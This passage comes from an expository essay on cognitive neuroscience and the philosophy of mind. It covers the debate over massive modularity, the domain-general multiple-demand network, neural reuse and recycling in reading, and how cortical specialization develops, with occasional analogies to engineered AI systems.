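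G.S., the stroke patient who lost much of his grammar, could still find rules in lists of numbers and do well on visual patterns. Each of those tasks may fall within one domain, so his case isn't a clear counterexample. A better test would be whether people like him can combine information from two domains, as in the example of the room.

Modules can sometimes cooperate without merging. The philosophers Gregory Currie and Kim Sterelny argued that no module could be responsible for understanding other minds, because any fact might help to show that someone is lying. In their example, Max's confederate claims to have withdrawn money in London that day, when the banks were closed for a holiday. Carruthers replies that the module for other minds needs no information about banks. It can infer that the claim is a lie if the confederate did not make the withdrawal, since he would remember whether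 he had. It then passes the question of whether he made the withdrawal to another system, which infers that he did not because the banks were closed. The first module then concludes that he lied.

AI services would work together in a similar way, exchanging questions and answers while each keeps its own store of information. Something still has to choose which system gets the question. Carruthers thinks that principles of salience and relevance could act as a "virtual executive", though he allows that a real one might be necessary.

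### Why abilities rise and fall together

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. This pattern, called the positive manifold, is hard to explain under massive modularity. If separate mechanisms handled words, numbers and shapes, there would be no obvious reason for someone good with words to be good with shapes too. Rabaglia, Marcus and Lane raised this objection in 2011. The natural alternative is that one general mechanism contributes to performance on all the tests.

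Defenders can reply that modules share parts. Suppose a person's score on each of two tests is the sum of a shared component and a separate one, and these components vary independently. If the shared component accounts for half the variation in each score, the scores correlate at 0.5, even though each ability also has its own mechanism.

The reply works, but it makes modules look much less like services. Damage to a shared component would impair every module that used it, and nobody could remove one module completely without affecting the others. If nearly all the modules share a component, that component is hard to distinguish from a general mechanism.

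### Two meanings of one word

Some researchers think the debate rests on a misunderstanding. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, distinguish three levels for describing a mind. The intentional level describes an agent, the "you" who believes and wants things. The functional level describes only mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, and the implementational level describes physical tissue. All three descriptions can be true at once. In their example, a patient complains of pain, the doctor explains that a nerve whose function is to relay pain signals is misfiring, and a drug reduces the swelling that pinches the nerve.

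They place Fodor at the intentional level of analysis. In their reading, his modules are the parts of the mind outside the control of "you", and his central systems are "you". Evolutionary psychologists work at the functional level, where a module is any mechanism with a function. No mechanism at that level has access to everything in the mind, so there is no unencapsulated system to contrast with the modules, which is why they call massive modularity "boringly axiomatic".

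Part of this seems right, since evidence that a mechanism is specialized is often not evidence that it is encapsulated. But encapsulation can make sense without a central "you". Pietraszewski and Wertz acknowledge that Fodor could have defined it as a limit on which other mechanisms' outputs a mechanism takes in. Engineers need this definition when they want to keep, say, a user's medical records away from one part of a system.

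Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, replies that the two sides are talking past each other only if, by "modularity", critics always mean encapsulation and defenders always mean function. He finds that many on both sides mean domain specificity, which requires no central agent. Barrett and Kurzban themselves wrote that functional specialization necessarily results in domain specificity.

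Egeland also denies that massive modularity follows from the theory of natural selection. In its simplest form, the Price equation states that selection changes the average value of a trait by Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄*, where *z* is an individual's value for the trait, *w* is its fitness and *w̄* is the average fitness. Biologists can use this equation to derive results such as the conditions under which selection favors helping relatives, but they can't use it to derive the claim that every mental mechanism has a narrow domain. Egeland therefore asks researchers to state which of Fodor's properties they mean by modularity and to derive testable predictions. In his view, only evidence can settle whether some mechanisms are domain-general and whether each mechanism has its own brain circuits.

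## Specialized regions beside a domain-general network

The stronger forms of massive modularity rule out any mechanism that works on problems of every kind. Researchers can look for such a mechanism with brain scans, which have shown regions with narrow specialties and, directly beside some of them, a network that becomes more active when almost any task gets harder.

### Locating regions in each person

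The best-supported specialized regions respond to faces, to language, or to thinking about what other people think. Some may also have other uses, but each responds much more strongly to its own subject than to closely matched comparisons.

Language is a particularly clear case. Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, describe a network in the left frontal and temporal lobes that is active when people produce or understand language, whether written, spoken or signed. Like Kean and colleagues, they locate it by finding the voxels (the small cubes of tissue that a scanner measures) that respond more to sentences than to made-up words, such as "gowled" and "tror". They use maps from 220 earlier volunteers to decide roughly where to look, then choose the voxels from each person's own scan.

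Gao and colleagues tested whether the result depends on what people do as they read. Fifty-two volunteers did several versions of the test. In the easiest, they only pressed a button after each sentence, and in one of the more demanding versions, they judged whether the content was positive or negative. Every version picked out the same voxels in a given person, though their locations varied from person to person.

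These differences between people can make group averages misleading. Suppose everyone has a language region next to an arithmetic region, but the border between them lies a centimeter further forward in some people than in others. If researchers average the scans, they will see an area that appears to do both jobs. In *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012) examined people individually and found that one part of Broca's area is quite specific to language, while the part around it responds to many demanding tasks.

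### A network that responds to difficulty

Most of the early evidence for domain-general regions also came from group averages, so a seemingly general region might have been several neighboring specialized regions. *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex* (Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher, 2013) therefore tested for overlap within individuals. Forty people did the first task in the table, and between 13 and 16 did each of the others.

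| Task | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Read a list, then say whether a given item was in it | Sentences | Made-up words |
| Add three numbers to a starting number | Numbers from 2 to 4 | Numbers from 6 to 8 |
| Remember locations in a grid | Four locations | Eight locations |
| Remember number words | Four words | Eight words |
| Press the button for the odd digit out | Position matches the button, as in "100" | Position conflicts with it, as in "212" |
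| The same task with words in place of digits | Position matches | Position conflicts |
| Name the color of a word's letters | Words such as "huge" | Color words, half of them in a mismatched color |

The first task can locate both kinds of region because the language network responds more to sentences, while the general regions respond more to made-up words, which are harder to remember. Fedorenko and colleagues used this difference to find up to 18 general regions in each person, then measured how those regions responded to all seven tasks. Most of the regions responded more to the harder version of at least six tasks, but three did so less consistently.

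Only part of the brain became more active. The language regions responded weakly or not at all to the same demands, even where they bordered the general regions. Another set of regions, the default mode network, becomes less active during demanding tasks.

John Duncan, a neuroscientist in Cambridge, calls the general regions the multiple-demand (MD) network. Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020), in *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, mapped it more precisely with scans of 449 adults. They divided each hemisphere into 180 areas, placing the borders separately for each person, and looked for areas that responded in three comparisons:

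- remembering which picture appeared two steps earlier, compared with spotting a fixed target
- working out how two pairs of shapes differ, compared with matching single shapes
- doing spoken arithmetic, compared with listening to stories

The active tissue forms nine patches. Four are on the outer surface of the frontal lobe, and a fifth is around the front of the insula, a fold of cortex beneath that surface. The other four are on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, along a groove in the parietal lobe, on the inner surface of the parietal lobe, and toward the back of the temporal lobe.

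Within these patches, 27 of the 180 areas responded in all three comparisons. Ten of them form the network's core because they responded more strongly than the average of the 27 in at least two comparisons. The other 17 are called the "penumbra". Although the core areas are far apart, their activity rises and falls together even when people are resting, more closely than activity in the penumbra does.

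Some frontal areas responded relatively more to the shape problems and some parietal areas relatively more to arithmetic, so the areas are not interchangeable. These differences were modest but very stable. When Assem and colleagues compared two separate groups of people, the pattern of activity across areas correlated at more than 0.98 for the same task, but only at about 0.5 to 0.6 for different tasks.

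*Precise Topology of Adjacent Domain-General and Sensory-Biased Regions in the Human Brain* reports that activity in the MD network is almost identical when visual and auditory tasks get harder, including within individuals. Language also activates the network when it takes effort, as when people listen to speech in a noisy room or read a language they know poorly, according to *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* (2026). When researchers used magnetic stimulation to disrupt regions that process word meanings, parts of the MD network became more active, perhaps to compensate (*Disrupting the semantic network shifts activity to domain-general brain regions*, 2026).

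### A model of the current task

Duncan proposed a more specific role for multiple-demand (MD) regions than effort or error checking, which most hard tasks involve and which could alone explain a response to difficulty. In *The multiple-demand (MD) system of the primate brain* (2010), he argued that people reach goals by putting together a series of sub-tasks, and that MD regions help define and control the parts of the resulting "mental programs". He and his colleagues now describe the network as building a model of the current task by binding together information from many brain systems in the right roles.

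The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *integrated intelligence from distributed brain activity* (2020) uses buying a cup of coffee to illustrate why the brain must combine different kinds of information correctly. The purchase requires a goal, some long-term knowledge, information from the senses and commands to the muscles. "I give her the money and she gives me the coffee" contains the same pieces as "she gives me the money and I give her the coffee", but only the first plan will work.

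The network's layout suits this job because its patches are spread widely enough to access different kinds of information, and their strong connections would let them combine it. Recordings from monkeys add some support, because single neurons in similar regions often respond to combinations of task features. For example, a neuron might respond to a certain picture only when a certain rule applies.

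In people, researchers can train a program to tell from the fine pattern of MD activity which stimulus a person saw, which rule they applied and which response they made. Karimi-Rouzbahani, Rich and Woolgar (2026), in *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network*, combined fMRI with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond. Visual regions first encoded which side of the screen a stimulus was on, and the MD network later encoded its finer position and the rule that applied to it. They also describe an earlier experiment in which the MD network represented the wrong information when people pressed the wrong button. One would expect this if people act on the model that the network holds.

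The recordings from monkeys are relevant to people only if monkeys have a comparable network. Mione, Prins and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque*, compared the two species by scanning 34 people and two macaques as they used eye movements to navigate a maze. A goal appeared briefly, and the subjects then had to choose at each step which of two open locations was closer to it. In the control task, only one location was open, so they had no choice to make.

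In people, the maze activated all nine patches and some neighboring regions involved in spatial attention. The monkeys' activity matched this fairly well on the inner surface of the frontal lobe and around the insula. But on the outer surface of the frontal lobe, the monkeys had one large patch where people have several, and only one of the two animals showed any parietal activity. Mione and colleagues caution against treating the missing parietal activity as a species difference, since it appeared in one animal. Monkeys probably have some version of the network, but one task and two animals are too little evidence to tell how close the match is.

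### Two findings that complicate the proposal

If the domain-general network holds an abstract model of the task, it should code a rule the same way whether a person is using their eyes or their ears. Jackson, Rich and colleagues (2025) tested this with 32 people in *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules*. Participants had to find the highest of four tones on some trials and the shortest of four lines on others. One of two rules told them which button to press for each position. For example, if the answer was the second item, one rule required the first button and the other the third.

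A program could identify which rule a person was using from their MD activity, in both auditory and visual tasks. The two tasks also drew on overlapping voxels. But a program trained on visual trials could not identify the rules on auditory trials. The network apparently uses the same resources for both senses but represents the rules differently. Anyone monitoring an AI system by reading its current task from a similar component would need to test the monitor on every kind of input.

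The experiment also shows that "domain-general" can mean that a network responds to many tasks, represents information about many tasks, or uses the same neurons for all of them. fMRI cannot establish the last, because even at its highest resolution a single measurement covers tens of thousands of neurons. *Flexible encoding of multiple task dimensions in human cerebral cortex* points out that a region could be general merely because it contains several groups of neurons, each with its own specialty.

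The other complication concerns timing. Gezici, Oymagil and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-general demands that deactivate multiple-demand regions*, examined the start of a task separately from the rest. In one of their experiments, 24 people listened to a series of ten letters and compared each with the one before it or, in the harder version, with the one three places back. MD regions are known to be more active while people do the harder version of such tasks. But when people began, the harder version produced less MD activity than the easier one. Gezici and colleagues found this kind of deactivation in four experiments with different designs. In a fifth, people's pupils became smaller at the start of more demanding tasks, although mental effort usually makes them larger.

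Their explanation is that people set up a program for the whole task when they begin, and that setting it up places a different demand on the brain from carrying it out. This does not fit easily with Duncan's idea that MD regions help to define such programs. Perhaps other regions set them up. But lower activity does not prove that a region contributes nothing, so MD regions might still take part in a way that reduces their overall signal.

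### What damage to the network does

None of these scans shows that people need the MD network. In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018) looked for evidence of this in 80 patients with lasting brain damage. They used puzzles made of shapes or letters to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge. They then estimated each patient's loss by comparing the scores with those expected from the patient's age and earlier IQ.

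MD and language regions lie close together and vary in position, so nobody can tell from a patient's lesion alone exactly which network it hit. Woolgar and colleagues used probabilities from scans of healthy people instead. They calculated the damage to each network as

*D* = Σ *d*(*v*) × *p*(*v*),

where *d*(*v*) is 1 if voxel *v* is damaged and 0 if it is not, and *p*(*v*) is the share of healthy volunteers for whom that voxel belonged to the network. A damaged voxel that belonged to the MD network in 60% of volunteers therefore counted six times as much as one that belonged to it in 10%.

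The table shows how the damage correlated with patients' scores. A negative number means that patients with more damage did worse. Verbal fluency is the number of words beginning with a given letter that a person can produce in a minute, adjusted here for fluid intelligence.

| | Change in fluid intelligence | Verbal fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the MD network | −0.30 | 0.17 (not significant) |
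| Damage to the language network | 0.04 (not significant) | −0.28 |

This is a double dissociation across a group of patients. It also provides evidence, which the cases of G.S. and S.A. could not, that damage elsewhere can impair reasoning more than language. The effects are modest, though. A correlation of −0.30 means that MD damage accounts for about 9% of the variation in how much fluid intelligence patients lost. Woolgar and colleagues also excluded people with obvious aphasia, so their sample provides little evidence about severe damage to the language network. The case of G.S. provides some.

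Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, studied many more patients and came to a different conclusion. They gave 12 visual pattern puzzles to 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain and to 165 healthy people. The healthy people solved 8.7 on average. Patients with damage outside the frontal lobes solved 8.1, which was not significantly worse. Those with left frontal damage solved 7.7, and those with right frontal damage solved 6.5.

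Brain scans were available for 176 of the patients. The 153 whose damage included part of the MD network did not score significantly lower than the 23 whose damage missed it. The extent of MD damage did not predict scores either. Cipolotti and colleagues conclude that fluid intelligence depends mainly on right frontal regions rather than on a more widely distributed network.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the two groups measured damage. Cipolotti and colleagues used the percentage of each lesion that fell within the MD network. By that measure, a 2 cubic centimeter lesion and a 40 cubic centimeter lesion would both score 50% if half of each lay inside the network, even though the second destroyed 20 times as much MD tissue. Woolgar and colleagues used a method that would distinguish the two. The comparison between patients with and without MD damage does not have this problem,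 but 23 patients is a small group.

The results also conflict less than the conclusions do. One part of the MD network, in the right frontal lobe, did predict scores in the larger study. Cipolotti and colleagues linked poor performance to damage in several places where Fedorenko and colleagues found MD regions, including the right middle frontal gyrus. People probably need some right frontal parts of the network to solve new problems, but it is much less clear whether they need the parietal parts as much.

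### Central system, controller or coordinator?

The MD network resembles the central systems that Fodor thought could not be modules, in that it works on many subjects and seems to have access to information from many sources. But Fodor's central systems also determine what a person believes, and at least some beliefs probably form without much help from the MD network. People often form beliefs without effort, as when someone reads that a bridge has closed and usually comes to believe it. Gao and colleagues note that the MD network does not respond when people simply read or listen to language that they understand.

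The information that researchers have decoded from the network also concerns the task at hand. Their experiments did not test whether the network compares a new idea with everything else a person believes, as Fodor's argument requires of a central system. Central thinking may rely partly on the network when a problem is hard, but the evidence does not show that the two are the same.

The domain-general network is a better candidate for a controller. Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues describe magnetic stimulation work suggesting that a right frontal part of the network causes task-relevant information to dominate in the rest of the network. In *A multi-demand operating system underlying diverse cognitive tasks*, Cai, Taghia and Menon (2024) found a pattern of brain activity that recurred in seven tasks. They compared the underlying system to a computer's operating system.

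In these experiments, though, the researchers told people what to do, so the results are about how the brain pursues a goal that a person has already accepted. They reveal little about how people choose goals or settle conflicts between them. A brain system can control how a person pursues a goal without being the source of what that person wants.

"Controller" can also suggest a single place that gives orders, and it is doubtful that this network has one. The network has nine patches, and Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues found evidence of at least two sub-networks whose activity follows different time courses. *Emergence in the brain, Part II* argues that some functions belong to groups of regions working together rather than to any one region. In its example, monkeys had to delay an eye movement during a memory task, and the activity that lasted through the delay depended on signals passing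 back and forth between a frontal and a parietal region.

The evidence best fits a network that is specialized for coordination but works on many subjects. In the patients studied by Woolgar and colleagues, damage to the network was associated with worse problem-solving but not with worse verbal fluency, which supports the view that its function is specialized. The network resembles Barrett and Kurzban's example of a search engine, which also applies a specialized function to many subjects, and it could count as a module on their loose definition. Defenders of massive modularity can therefore accommodate it, but only if they allow one module to work on almost any subject.

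A coordinating part like this would be hard to run as a separate service. Engineers can test a speech recognizer alone, but they would have to test a coordinator with the systems it coordinates or with realistic substitutes for them. The results might not hold for a different set of systems.

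## Neural reuse and neuronal recycling

Some researchers think a typical brain region contributes to several very different abilities. Broca's area, for example, is best known for its role in speech, but it is also active when people prepare movements, recognize other people's actions or listen to music. If these researchers are right, the specialized regions that border the multiple-demand network, which each seem to have one main job, may not be as much easier to separate than the network itself as they look.

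Neural reuse happens when a circuit that already has one use acquires another, either as a species evolves or as a person develops. The circuit often keeps its original use. Unlike the reorganization that can follow a brain injury, reuse happens in healthy brains, and the circuit itself may hardly change. It may only form new connections with other parts of the brain. In *Neural reuse*, Anderson (2010) compared four theories of how this happens, including his own.

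Reuse does not imply that circuits are interchangeable. Anderson distinguishes a circuit's "working", the basic operation it performs, from its "uses", the tasks it contributes to. A circuit that holds items in order might help someone both dial a phone number and play a tune. Its working would be very specific, but the circuit would not be functionally specialized, because it would not contribute much more to one kind of task than to others.

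Discussions of reuse often combine three claims, each of which could be true without the others:

- A typical brain region serves several functions.
- Functions differ mainly in how regions work together, and less in which regions take part.
- New skills take over circuits that evolved for something else.

### Counting the uses of each region

Anderson used a database of published fMRI experiments to find out how many functions a typical region serves. Each experiment had subtracted activity during a control task from activity during the main task. He kept 1,469 experiments that each belonged to just one of 11 domains, such as vision, emotion, mathematics or reasoning. He divided the cortex into 998 small regions, assigned each of the 10,701 reported activations to the region with the nearest center, and counted the domains in which each region was active.

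Of these regions, 968 were active in at least one experiment, and 92% of those were active in two or more domains. The average was 4.3 of the 11 domains. When Anderson divided the cortex into 66 larger regions, the average rose to 9.1.

Anderson also tested the prediction that recently evolved functions should use more scattered brain regions than older ones. The later a function evolved, the more existing circuits it could draw on, and the useful ones would not necessarily be close together. In his data, language had the most scattered activity of the eight domains he compared, and attention had the least.

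### How much of the overlap is real?

These counts may exaggerate how many uses a circuit has, partly because published locations usually come from group averages. Averaging can make two neighboring specialized regions look like one region with two functions, as in Broca's area.

Coarse measurement has a similar effect, because a large region can contain several specialized circuits. The drop from 9.1 domains in large regions to 4.3 in small ones is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence. The small regions had only about 11 activations each, compared with about 160 for the large ones, and a region with so few activations will miss some domains by chance.

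Subtraction can also fail to remove activity caused by task difficulty. If the main task is harder than the control task, the multiple-demand network will be more active during the main task, whatever the subject matter. Its regions would then appear active in tasks from nearly every domain, which shows that some regions are domain-general but not that specialized regions have additional functions.

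Activity in a region during a task does not show that the task needs that region, so the strongest evidence that tasks share a region comes from experiments that disrupt the brain. Anderson describes a 2003 study in which Roux and colleagues electrically stimulated a site in the left angular gyrus, in the parietal lobe, and interfered with both calculation and people's awareness of their own fingers. In 2005, Rusconi and colleagues found that magnetic stimulation over the same gyrus disrupted both finger awareness and number comparison.

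One explanation for the overlap between the brain circuits for fingers and numbers is that children count on their fingers. Another is that both abilities need the same basic operation. Anderson and Penner-Wilger (2013), in *Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain*, looked for other tasks that activate a small frontal site involved in both. They found 80, including judging alphabetical order and making a memorized sequence of eye movements, and inferred that the site may provide ordered storage.

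Stimulation can affect two neighboring circuits at once, so these experiments do not completely rule out that each circuit is specialized. Still, some sharing is probably real, even if it is less common than the counts suggest.

### The same circuits with different partners

Anderson proposes that functions that share many regions, such as reading and arithmetic, differ in how they combine those regions. The invented example below has three skills that draw on four circuits.

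| | Shape analysis | Ordered storage | Speech sounds | Attention shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading aloud | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding spoken numbers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planning a route on a map | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

People detect a target on their right faster after seeing a large number. This suggests that they picture numbers on a line and add by moving along it, using some of the same mechanisms that shift attention in space.

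Suppose that all the circuits within a skill have to exchange information with one another. Each skill then needs three circuits and three connections. Reading and adding share two circuits, ordered storage and speech sounds, but only the one connection between them. A standard measure of overlap is

*D* = 2*s* / (*n*₁ + *n*₂),

where *s* is the number of shared items and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of items in each set. For reading and adding, *D* is 4/6, or 0.67, for circuits and 2/6, or 0.33, for connections.

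Anderson and Penner-Wilger calculated the same measure for real brain activity in 1,127 experiments from ten domains. They counted two regions as connected if both were active in the same tasks more often than their separate rates of activity would predict. Domains should share few regions and few connections in a brain made of separate modules, and many of both in a brain where every region contributes to everything. Reuse predicts that domains will share many regions but few connections.

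The average overlap between two domains was 0.60 for regions and 0.09 for connections, compared with 0.50 and 0.14 in random networks of the same size. Domains therefore shared more regions and fewer connections than expected by chance, as neural reuse predicts. The differences are modest, and the calculation relies on the same kind of published locations as the counts of domains. The "connections" are only statistical and do not show that the regions exchanged information.

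### How reading finds a place in the brain

Reading is a good test of whether new skills take over old circuits, because writing is too recent for evolution to have produced a brain region for reading. Yet people who can read have an area in the left hemisphere, the visual word form area, that responds strongly to written words. It is in about the same place whatever language and script they use.

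The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen explain this with their neuronal recycling hypothesis. They propose that people can learn a cultural skill only if the brain has a "neuronal niche" for it, a set of circuits that can already do most of what the skill requires. Learning then adapts those circuits. Anderson's theory is mostly about reuse during evolution, whereas recycling happens within one person's lifetime.

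The hypothesis implies that the brain limits what people can invent. If writing must suit existing circuits, scripts should resemble one another, and in some ways they do. Anderson cites work by Changizi and colleagues, who found that letters average about three strokes across writing systems. The ways strokes meet, as in a T or a Y, also occur with consistent frequencies.

A poor fit between the skill and the old circuit should make learning harder. For example, the visual system initially treats mirror images as the same, according to *The impact of learning to read on visual processing*. This helps a child recognize a cup whichever way its handle points, but the child has to overcome it to tell "b" from "d".

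### Does reading displace anything?

Recycling could also impair whatever the circuits did before. According to *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, the core tenet of the hypothesis, when applied to reading, is that words compete with older categories, such as faces, for cortical territory.

*How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues, 2010) provided early support. It compared adults who could not read, adults who had learned late and adults who had learned as children. In those who could not read, the area that usually responds to words responded to faces. In readers, according to *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition*, responses to faces were largely in the right hemisphere. This suggested that responses to words had displaced responses to faces in the left hemisphere.

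Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2019) came to a different conclusion in *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction*. They scanned more than 90 adults in northern India who ranged from completely illiterate to highly literate. The better readers had more similar responses to text and faces, and their responses to other kinds of images were no smaller, as if reading had joined the existing uses of the tissue without replacing them.

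Behavioral tests also give little sign that learning to read impairs visual recognition. *Does neuronal recycling result in destructive competition?* reports on 97 people from the same social background, some of whom could not read. The readers were better at recognizing objects, even after adjusting for cognitive ability and familiarity with tests.

These studies compared different people, so they could not show what a reader's word area did before that person learned to read. Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times before and during their first year of school. The future word area had only weak preferences at first, with some parts responding slightly more to tools, and it had not been a face area. The paper therefore revises the recycling hypothesis to propose that words take over weakly specialized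 tissue and leave established responses alone. *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex* explains that faces may end up mostly on the right because words prevent the face areas on the left from growing.

In *Cortical recycling in high-level visual cortex during childhood development* (2020), Nordt, Gomez and colleagues followed 29 children for one to five years and showed them pictures that included hands and other limbs. Between the ages of 5–9 and 13–17, the volume of tissue in the left hemisphere that preferred words roughly doubled, from about 500 to 1,000 cubic millimeters. The volume that preferred limbs halved, while the volume that preferred faces grew. Where the preference for words or faces strengthened, the preference for limbs tended to weaken, so Nordt and colleagues concluded that the tissue had changed its function.

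A preference is relative, though, so it can change without the loss of an earlier response. In the tissue that came to prefer words, the response to words rose but the response to limbs did not fall significantly, so words could be an added use. In the shrinking limb region, the response to limbs fell and the response to adult faces rose, which looks more like replacement.

*Limb-selective regions in the lateral temporal lobe shrink from childhood to adulthood* (Cohnen, Kahler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that learning to read does not fully explain why limb regions shrink. The researchers compared 21 children aged 10 to 12 with 20 adults. They again found less tissue that responded most strongly to limbs in the adults, including in a second region on the side of the brain. On the left, that region was about half as large in adults as in children. They note that children look at hands more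 than adults do, while adults look more at text, so a change in what people look at may shrink limb regions even where no other category takes over. Viewing habits alone would not explain why the change was greater on the left, where reading also has its main effect. Nobody yet knows whether the change makes people worse at anything.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that reading changes brain tissue that used to respond most strongly to other things, but little sign that this harms the recognition of faces or objects. It is harder to establish whether the tissue evolved for something else, because a region that responds most strongly to limbs in a five-year-old may have come to do so through years of looking at hands.

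### Modules that share tissue

Defenders of modules can accept a good deal of reuse by distinguishing functional from anatomical modularity. Functional modularity means that the mind consists of specialized subsystems that can change separately. Anatomical modularity adds that each subsystem has a small, dedicated region of the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls systems with their own circuits "strongly localized" and systems that occupy overlapping networks "weakly localized".

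Anderson argues that reuse refutes anatomical modularity but leaves functional modularity open. Carruthers expects modules to share parts wherever this saves energy without making them much less efficient. He compares modules to the components of a hi-fi system, in which someone can replace the speakers and keep the tape deck.

Anderson replies that the brain may be more like a boom box, whose radio and tape player share chips and transistors. Changing a chip to improve the radio might also change how the tape player sounds. If functional modules have to be separately modifiable, they cannot share parts this thoroughly. The philosopher John Zerilli similarly argues that modules sharing so much tissue would keep few features of the classical module. Fodor's typical module, for example, has its own circuits and its own pattern of breakdown, and heavy sharing makes both harder to maintain.

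This objection depends on how much modules share. Two systems with one part in common can still change in many ways without affecting each other. G.S. lost much of his grammar but could still find number rules, which shows that some functions can be lost while others remain. Anderson considers such selective losses the exception after brain injury, and notes that even famous patients often have several impairments.

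Heavy sharing should also cause interference when two tasks need the same circuit at once. Anderson accepts this, but thinks it rarely mattered to our ancestors because they seldom faced all their problems together. People who operate complex machinery face many demands at once and sometimes make dangerous mistakes as a result.

### What is lost with one circuit

In the invented example, the three skills are useful and distinct, but each circuit supports more than one of them. The table shows the effect of removing a circuit if nothing else compensates.

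| Circuit removed | Skills lost | Skills kept |
|---|---|---|
| Shape analysis | Reading, route planning | Adding |
| Ordered storage | All three | None |
| Speech sounds | Reading, adding | Route planning |
| Attention shifting | Adding, route planning | Reading |

Cutting a connection would remove reading alone, but removing a circuit would not. Only reading uses the connection between shape analysis and speech sounds, and only adding uses the one between speech sounds and attention shifting. If one patient lost the first connection and another lost the second, the two patients would show a double dissociation between reading and adding, even though these skills share two of their three circuits.

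Running reading as a separate service would be harder than disabling it. An engineer would have to extract three of the four circuits, including two of the three that each other skill needs. Any change that improved ordered storage for reading might make it worse for adding, so the engineer would have to retest every skill.

Anderson notes that a program can reuse a component by copying it, while a brain has to reuse the same physical circuit. With a copy for each skill, the example would need nine circuits instead of four, but an engineer could then remove or modify reading without affecting the other skills. Any flaw in the original circuit would still be present in every copy. Anderson suggests that AI engineers instead consider building low-level components that serve many abilities. That would avoid the duplication but make the abilities harder to separate.

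## How cortical specialization develops

Reading shows that experience can give brain tissue a specialty that evolution could not have prepared. It is less clear how regions for faces or places get their specialties, because faces and places mattered to our ancestors long before writing did. If genes specified each region's job in advance, the brain would be a little like a planned set of software services. A network trained as a whole is the better comparison if regions acquire their jobs by developing together.

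### Genes, gradual change and competition

Nativists hold that genes specify what the main areas of the cortex do, and that experience fills in the details. They have good evidence that genes influence where areas form. In the embryo, a gene called *Emx2* is more active toward the back of the cortex than toward the front. In 2000, Bishop, Goudreau and O'Leary reported that in mice without a working copy of this gene, the visual areas shrink and areas further forward expand. But a gene can affect where an area forms without determining what its circuits compute.

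The psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued in *Beyond Modularity* (1992) that modules form during development, through a process she called gradual modularization, rather than being present from the start. In her account, infants have mechanisms that suit some inputs slightly better than others. For example, a mechanism that is good at following rapid sequences of sound will process a lot of speech, and after years of this it may process little else.

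Her work on genetic disorders shows why adults can be a poor guide to how the mind starts out. Adults with Williams syndrome usually have much better vocabularies than adults with Down syndrome but do worse with numbers, so Williams syndrome seems to spare a language module and damage a number module. In 1999, Paterson, Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues tested very young children and found that the two groups were equally late in learning words, and that the children with Williams syndrome were better at telling small numbers of objects apart. A double dissociation in adults therefore does not show that the two abilities were separate from the start.

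Mark Johnson, a developmental neuroscientist who worked with Karmiloff-Smith, proposed interactive specialization, a related theory about brain regions and the connections between them. At first, several regions respond to the same input, with slight biases from their position, cell types and connections. The region that responds best strengthens its response, while the others lose theirs.

Small biases can grow quickly this way. Suppose region A responds to faces with a strength of 1.1 and region B with a strength of 1.0. If each new face raises the stronger response by 10% and lowers the weaker one by 10%, A will respond about eight times as strongly as B after ten faces.

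Johnson also proposed that structures beneath the cortex first draw infants' eyes to faces, and that cortical mechanisms later take over. The neurobiologist Margaret Livingstone and her colleagues supported this model in a 2018 letter, though they rejected the idea that infants are born with a template of a face.

The accounts make different predictions, at least in their simplest forms.

| | Newborns | Without the usual experience | With input from a different sense |
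|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic specification | Areas already have their specialties, or acquire them as the brain matures | The area still forms, though it may deteriorate | The area keeps its original way of processing |
| Gradual modularization | Some mechanisms suit certain inputs slightly better | The module does not form | The area can acquire a new specialty |
| Interactive specialization | Regions respond broadly, with slight biases | No region narrows to the missing subject | The new specialty depends on the new input and on the region's other connections |

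### Sending vision to the auditory cortex

Mriganka Sur and his colleagues tested the effect of new input in ferrets, which are born while the connections from their eyes are still growing. In newborns, the researchers removed some of the usual targets of these connections and cut off the input from the ears to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals to the auditory cortex. Fibers from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, so the auditory cortex received visual signals.

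In 2000, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur reported that many cells in this rewired cortex responded to edges at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. Cells that responded to different angles formed pinwheel patterns, though these were less orderly than those in the visual cortex.

Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur then tested whether the animals used these signals as vision. They rewired only one hemisphere and trained the ferrets to go to one spout after a sound and another after a light that the normal hemisphere could process. When they later showed a light that only the rewired pathway could process, the ferrets usually went to the light spout.

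The results are hard to reconcile with the view that genes fix what each area computes. They are weaker evidence against genetic influence in general, because the rewired map was imperfect and the surgery involved only early sensory processing. Nobody has shown that a language region could just as easily have become a face region. Auditory and visual cortex may also perform similar basic operations. In Anderson's terms, the rewired area would then have a new use but much the same "working".

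### Monkeys that never saw a face

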